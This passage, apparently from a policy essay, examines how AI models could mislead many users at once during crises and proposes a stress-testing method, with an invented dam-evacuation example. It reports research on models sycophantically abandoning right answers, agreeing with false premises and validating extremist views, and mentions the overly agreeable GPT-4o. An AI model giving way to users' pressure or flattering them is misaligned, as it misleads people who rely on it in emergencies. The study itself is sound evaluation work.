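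*Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* points out that the test measured chatbots' answers, not their effects on people. There is some evidence that such answers do affect people. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) cites studies in which uncritical validation made people more extreme in their attitudes and less inclined to help others. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has also tested 11 chatbots on a new benchmark for radicalisation risk.

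### After a polarising event

Nobody has yet measured how ordinary assistants affect people's beliefs in the days after a political killing or a disputed election. The crisis experiments tested real believers soon after such events, but researchers had instructed the model to debunk. FitzGerald and colleagues tested assistants' normal behaviour, but with scripted questions. Dukić and colleagues followed whole conversations, but with invented users and prompts that were not about a recent event. After a killing such as Kirk's, thousands of angry people may bring the same grievance to the same assistant, and none of this research shows whether it would calm them or agree with them.

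The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run for beliefs. Costello and colleagues had participants talking to a model within three days of the Trump shooting. They could add a group that talks to an ordinary assistant with no instructions. Ideally, this group would ask whatever they liked, and another group would use a search engine.

Support for violence is much harder to study because it is rare. Suppose that 1% of people would approve of a revenge attack, and that talking to an assistant raises this to 1.1%. If a million people asked about the killing, a thousand more would approve of revenge. To detect that change reliably, an experiment would need about 160,000 people in each group, more than a hundred times the total number in the Kirk study's main analysis. Experiments of the usual size can rule out a large effect on most users, but they could miss an effect this small, which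 could still matter when millions of people are asking.

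## How can synchronized harm be tested for and limited?

Most tests of AI models score one reply to each question against a fixed answer and average the scores. This works well enough when users ask different things. But in a crisis many people ask the same question, and a model that answers 97 out of 100 questions correctly could mislead all of them if that question is one of the other three.

Disaster benchmarks share this limitation. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 3,000 questions about eight kinds of disaster, under three conditions. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 scored 93.1% from memory, 96.7% with one useful passage mixed with four distracting ones, and 99.7% with the useful passage alone. For 200 open questions, human annotators counted how many of the necessary facts each answer contained. GPT-5.2 included 93.5% of those facts with the mixed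 passages, though it sometimes left out figures such as the number of casualties.

These scores show that a good model can read a disaster report well. But the five passages always included the useful one, which may not exist yet an hour after an earthquake. Chen and colleagues also tested only English, and they removed the randomness from the models' replies to make the comparison fair. A test for synchronized harm needs that randomness, because it determines whether a thousand people who ask the same question get the same answer or different ones.

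### A stress test, step by step

A stress test for assistants would replay a crisis and measure what a whole population of users reads, hour by hour. An auditor could run it in six steps:

1. Choose a past crisis and collect the alerts, articles and posts about it, with the time each one appeared. At each simulated hour, let the assistants search only what existed by then.
2. Write the main question as different people would ask it. Some versions should be neutral, some alarmed and some dismissive, in several wordings and in the main local languages. Ask from new accounts and from accounts with a stored history.
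3. Put every version to every product many times within the same hour. Follow some replies with a challenge such as "Are you sure?"
4. Record the error rate, how often all the products fail on the same version, and the gap between neutral and fearful askers. Also record how long each product takes to correct itself once an official correction exists, and what each reply advises the user to do.
5. Feed these results into a population model, a calculation of how many people ask, which product they use, how many act on the answer, and what the roads, shelters or phone lines can handle.
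6. Compare the outcome with limits chosen before the test began.

The first step is the hardest. Current models may have learned during training how the crisis ended, so the auditor must either use a model whose knowledge cutoff predates the crisis or change the names and details. Only the companies can easily replace an assistant's live search with an archive, but outsiders can instead prepare questions in advance and start the test when a real crisis begins. Suzgun and colleagues showed with their same-day BBC questions that live testing of complete products is practical.

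The auditor should include versions of each question that take a claim for granted, such as "Now that they've cancelled the warning, can I go home?", because *SWAY* (2026) found in tests of six models that such phrasing draws agreement. A model can give a wrong answer in Hindi because it lacks the fact in Hindi, or because it has the fact but gives way to the user. Better Hindi sources would fix only the first problem, so tests across languages also need a control that separates the two. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does this by asking each question once without pressure and once with it.

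Each test needs to be repeated because rare errors are easy to miss. If a product gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, there is about a one in three chance that 20 attempts will all miss the error, but 100 attempts will almost always catch it at least once. Repetition cannot replace testing a variety of crises, though. Even an auditor who replays 20 crises without seeing a general failure cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen in one crisis out of seven.

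Testing three attitudes, five wordings, two languages, two kinds of account, six points in time and seven products, with 30 attempts at each combination, would produce 75,600 answers for one crisis. That is a large but realistic amount of work. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that IFPG's test before the midterms covered 151,872 answers about 63 races.

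### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a dam above a town starts to leak, and at 6 pm officials order the low-lying districts to leave. At 6.15 a false post claims that officials have lifted the order. Over the next hour, ten thousand residents each consult one of three assistants. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Assistant | Share of users | False all-clear, neutral question | False all-clear, doubting question | Time to correct after official denial |
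|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4% | 40% | 90 minutes |
| B | 30% | 2% | 30% | 40 minutes |
| C | 20% | 3% | 5% | 20 minutes |

If everyone asked the neutral question ("Is the evacuation order still in force?"), 3.2% of users, or 320 people, would get a false all-clear. With the doubting question ("They've called off the evacuation, haven't they?"), the rate rises to 30%. If 60% of users have seen the post and ask the doubting question, while the rest ask the neutral one, about 1,930 people get a false all-clear. If half of them act on it, about 960 stay in the path of the water.

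A second opinion would help less than the table suggests. Suppose the auditor tried ten wordings of the doubting question, and assistant A was always wrong on four of them and B only on three of those four. Someone who checked A's answer with B would get two false all-clears 30% of the time, compared with 12% if the errors were independent. The auditor can use such results in the formulas given earlier to estimate the error correlation and the effective number of independent answers.

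The other 8,070 people correctly learn that they have to leave. Suppose they set off at once in 3,000 cars, and all three assistants recommend the same bridge. If the bridge carries 1,000 cars an hour and the water arrives in two hours, 1,000 cars carrying about 2,700 people will still be waiting to cross when it does. The correct answers would then leave more people in danger than the wrong ones, and a test of accuracy would not detect this. If the assistants sent a third of the drivers to another bridge with half the capacity, everyone would get across just in time.

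Suppose the auditor had set three limits beforehand: at most 5% of users get a false all-clear, every product corrects itself within an hour of the official denial, and no recommended route gets more traffic than it can carry before the water arrives. The assistants would have broken all three. If the auditor had asked only the neutral question, they would have met the first. Setting the limits early makes it harder for a company to argue afterwards that the doubting question was unfair or that 19% was acceptable.

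### How far can simulated people be trusted?

The least certain number in the example is the share of people who act on a false all-clear. If it is 10% rather than 50%, about 190 people stay home instead of 960. Nobody has measured this share for assistants in a real disaster, so a population model should give a range.

*Guide Me Out* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) uses language models to simulate the population as well, in an evacuation benchmark. Unlike most benchmarks, it scores what happens to people. An AI operator guides three simulated civilians through a town map with 12 threats, and each civilian reaches an exit, runs into a threat or runs out of time. On easy maps, individual messages reduced the share who ran into a threat by about 30 percentage points compared with a message broadcast to everyone. On hard maps, 52% of civilians ran out of time when one of the two models sent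 individual messages, compared with 13% under a broadcast every third turn. Every strategy was less safe when the threats moved.

The benchmark is a useful start, but it includes only three civilians, too few to test whether a crowd following the same advice would block a bridge. The same models also played the operator and the civilians, and a model may follow instructions written in its own style more readily than a frightened person would.

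Simulated people may also copy each other too much, as the AI listeners did in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues. With ranked lists, models without built-in step-by-step reasoning moved about three times as far from their independent choices as reasoning models did. In all 13 models, the first 30 listeners' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent listeners did. An auditor who simulated a town with such models could see an information cascade that real residents would not produce, and could shrink it just by switching models.

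A simpler model is probably better for now. The auditor can use surveys of how people responded to past warnings, run the calculation with cautious and pessimistic values, and see whether the assistants stay within the limits in both cases. Simulated people can then help find failures the auditor had not thought of, but real evidence has to confirm them.

### What banks and emergency planners do

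Central banks have run similar tests since the financial crisis of 2008. Each year the US Federal Reserve publishes a scenario for a hypothetical severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and calculates how much capital each large bank would have left. All the banks face the same scenario, and the minimum capital they must have left is known in advance.

A stress test can still miss the danger if it uses the wrong scenario. The Fed's severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term interest rates near zero, but rising rates weakened Silicon Valley Bank. The bank was not due to take the test until 2024 in any case. A test of AI assistants based on Hawaii's tsunami warning could similarly miss a failure that appears only when two agencies contradict each other.

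British regulators also require reverse stress tests, in which a bank assumes it has collapsed and works out what could have caused it. An AI developer could assume that half its users received a false all-clear one evening, then look for any single fault that could have caused it. Such a fault could be a stale weather feed, a routing rule that treats users' questions as fraud, or a change to the system prompt.

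Emergency exercises mainly test how people respond. An exercise for assistants could begin with a county official discovering at 3 am that a chatbot is telling residents to stay put. The organisers would time how long the official takes to reach someone at the company who can correct it. In 2024 Grok repeated its false claim about ballot deadlines for 10 days, so this step may cause some of the longest delays. Exercises help only if someone acts on the results. After rehearsing a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016, British officials concluded that the country was not ready for one, but the government had not carried out all the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

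### What companies and regulators did in 2026

Companies' published tests concentrate on elections, which are crises with a date known in advance. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude searches the web when asked about the midterms. Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions, each worded three ways. Opus 4.7 ran a search for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%.

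A stress test should vary the wording. But Anthropic reports overall rates, which do not show whether the two models skipped the search on the same questions. A search also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and Claude later did poorly in IFPG's test. Anthropic's other election tests concern misuse. One pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, and another simulates people trying to run influence campaigns.

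OpenAI also has teams that look for people who use its products to interfere with elections or discourage voting. These defences would not detect a correlated failure, in which users ask ordinary questions and the problem is in the answers.

The companies' efforts are uneven. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported in June that xAI had no clear election policies and that Meta's election statement did not describe any safeguards for its AI assistant. Perplexity's 2024 election hub, which had official data, was no longer active. Google still kept AI answers about elections out of its default search results but gave them in Gemini and AI Mode, which makes it hard for users to know when to expect them.

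The European Union has two sets of rules that could cover synchronized harm. The first is the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online services. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the act. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, including those to elections, public security and health, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

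OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that many conversations involve no search, and that it is unclear how far the DSA's obligations extend to these. This is a serious gap for crises, because ChatGPT probably hadn't run a search when it denied Maduro's capture.

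The designation also gives approved researchers a right to request data for studies of systemic risk. They could ask how many people received a particular wrong answer in a particular hour, which no public audit has reported so far. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study Google's AI Overviews.

The second set of rules is the AI Act, which since August 2 has allowed the Commission to evaluate advanced models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Shortly before these powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

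Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code always requires them to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An honest mistake that reaches millions of people fits none of these well. But developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety and society, and write a scenario for each one they identify. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example. A company could add a scenario about a shared crisis, but it doesn't have to.

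The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also applies only to models, not to complete AI systems. But many of the faults that could mislead everyone at once lie outside the model, in the search system, the routing rules or the standing instructions, as with Grok's extremist replies in July 2025.

### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

A stress test that only penalised assistants for giving way to users would reward them for keeping their answers even when they should change them. Facts change during a crisis, and a user who objects to an answer may have new information, such as having just heard a siren.

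Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both sides of this problem in four small models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee counted how often the model abandoned a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

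change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

One of the models, Qwen3-4B, got 66% of the questions right at first. When it could write a full reply to the challenge, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When it had to stop after 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and accuracy did not improve. A company that shortened replies to save computing power during a surge of questions might therefore leave more of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

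The formula also implies that the same behaviour could help early in a crisis and do harm later. With Qwen3-4B's rates for full replies, a challenge improves accuracy as long as fewer than 76% of first answers are right. Challenges would raise accuracy by about nine percentage points if 60% of first answers were right in the first hour, and lower it by about eight if 90% were right by the evening. These estimates assume that the rates stay the same as the news develops, and they rely on Lee's tests of small models on exam questions.

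Larger models show a similar link between resisting users and ignoring good evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a claim to factual questions and attributed it either to the user or to a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. Half the claims were false and would replace a right answer, while the rest were true and would correct a wrong one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted the credible source's claim only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

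Instructions against sycophancy lowered both figures. When the user and a more credible source made different claims, though, models that changed their answer adopted the source's claim more often than the user's. This supports giving the model the official alert. But most models gave a user's report of a lookup result almost as much weight as the lookup itself. A user who writes "the warning centre's site says it's cancelled" could therefore have nearly the same effect as the warning centre, so the assistant should fetch the bulletin itself.

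Better training may weaken the link. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, 2026) rewards a model separately for resisting pressure and for using evidence, because a single score doesn't distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring evidence. The method reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test that differed from the training. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) instead changes how much attention a model gives to different parts of the conversation. Compared with the best rival method, it lowered the rate of giving in to pressure by an average of 18.8 points across five models and raised the rate of justified changes by an average of 5.5 points.

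Adding an instruction to the prompt is a less reliable remedy. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason and found no measurable effect, while *SWAY* found that a plain instruction against sycophancy sometimes increased it. Having the model consider how it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite worked better. Instructions can still help, as OpenAI reduced the harm from its overly agreeable GPT-4o by changing the system prompt, but a company should test them before an emergency.

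### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is for an assistant to admit when it doesn't know, which chatbots now do much less often than in 2024. But this also withholds some correct answers. Suppose that, in the first hour of a crisis, greater caution reduces wrong answers from 20% to 5% of replies and right ones from 80% to 45%. It then prevents 15 wrong answers for every 35 right ones lost, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. A false all-clear in a flood probably meets that condition, but a wrong answer about which shelters are open may not.

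An assistant can reduce this drawback by withholding only the uncertain part. It can tell the user that officials ordered an evacuation at 6 pm, that it has found no cancellation from them, and where they publish updates. Replying only "I can't confirm that" would be much worse, because someone deciding whether to leave might wait for confirmation.

Giving assistants access to licensed news is a second remedy. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, February 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit that tested three voice assistants on 20 false claims. Each claim was put to them in an innocent question, a leading question and a request for a radio-style script that presented it as true. ChatGPT Voice repeated the falsehood in 13 of 60 replies, Gemini Live in 14 and Amazon's Alexa+ in none. Amazon attributed Alexa+'s result partly to its agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters, the *New York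 Times* and other publishers, including more than 200 American local newspapers.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't establish that licensed news was the cause. Most of ChatGPT's and Gemini's failures came from the requests for fake scripts, which a company can block without using any news. On the 40 innocent and leading questions, each failed between three and five times. Amazon also mentioned other safeguards, and none of the companies discloses enough for outsiders to separate the causes. Alexa later made mistakes in the *Washington Post*'s test of voter guides, so access to good journalism evidently does not prevent every error. Licences cost money, and they may cover a flood in Ohio far better than one in Mozambique. Relying on one news agency would also carry the same risk as sharing Democracy Works' voting data.

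For warnings, an official feed is a more direct source than a newspaper. In the severe-weather test described earlier, access to official alerts eliminated false reassurance. The assistant should also put the time of the latest bulletin in the first line of its answer. This adds only a few words, and it helps people who see only a screenshot, since someone who reads "in force at 3.20 pm" at 6 pm can tell that they need to check again.

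Official information can also be false, outdated or unclear. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false ballistic missile alert and took 38 minutes to send a correction. An assistant that repeated the alert would have spread the error. Agencies may also have too few people to keep their information current. Bittle (2026), in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, reports that American agencies are short-staffed after government cuts, and quotes Amber Silver, an expert in disaster communication, on how little reliable data victims can get. Emergency managers also tend to use jargon and leave things out, as Bittle found in the report that described the Alabama hurricane graphic. An assistant could put a confusing alert into plain language, but each paraphrase could introduce an error.

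Companies can limit the harm from their own mistakes by releasing updates in stages. A first stage of 1% of users would have exposed about five million people to the overly agreeable GPT-4o instead of 500 million. This would have helped only if OpenAI had been measuring something other than user approval, since users in its earlier trial liked the new version. Companies could also postpone optional updates when an election or a hurricane is approaching. They would still need to be able to release urgent corrections to everyone at once, which could spread a new mistake just as fast.

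A surge of similar questions is a warning sign. If 50,000 people in one region ask about tap water within ten minutes, the AI company could require a web search for all such questions, have staff check a sample of the answers, and phone the water utility. It could detect the surge by counting topics and places without anyone reading individual conversations, but people may still object to a company tracking what a city is worried about. The counts would also be sensitive. If the company noticed thousands of savers asking about the same bank, it would know of a possible run before the regulator did, and a leak of that information could cause a run.

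A company can also correct answers it has already given. Unlike a radio station, it has a record of which users received the false all-clear and could notify them. The experiments on conspiracy theories are encouraging, since a prompt and specific correction more than reversed the false beliefs. But some people will have deleted the app or closed it for the night, and a notification cannot reach those who saw only a screenshot. A correction telling 200,000 people at once that they do have to leave could also jam the roads, so it needs the same planning as the original advice.

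The final remedy is to use assistants that differ from one another. This suits advice on routes and shelters, as with CrisisChat, but not the question of whether a warning is in force. For questions that nobody can answer yet, diversity helps only if the assistants have different evidence, because retraining cannot supply information missing from shared data, as Cohen and colleagues showed. In a flood, a second river gauge or a reporter in the town could therefore do more to prevent a shared mistake than another assistant searching the same web pages.
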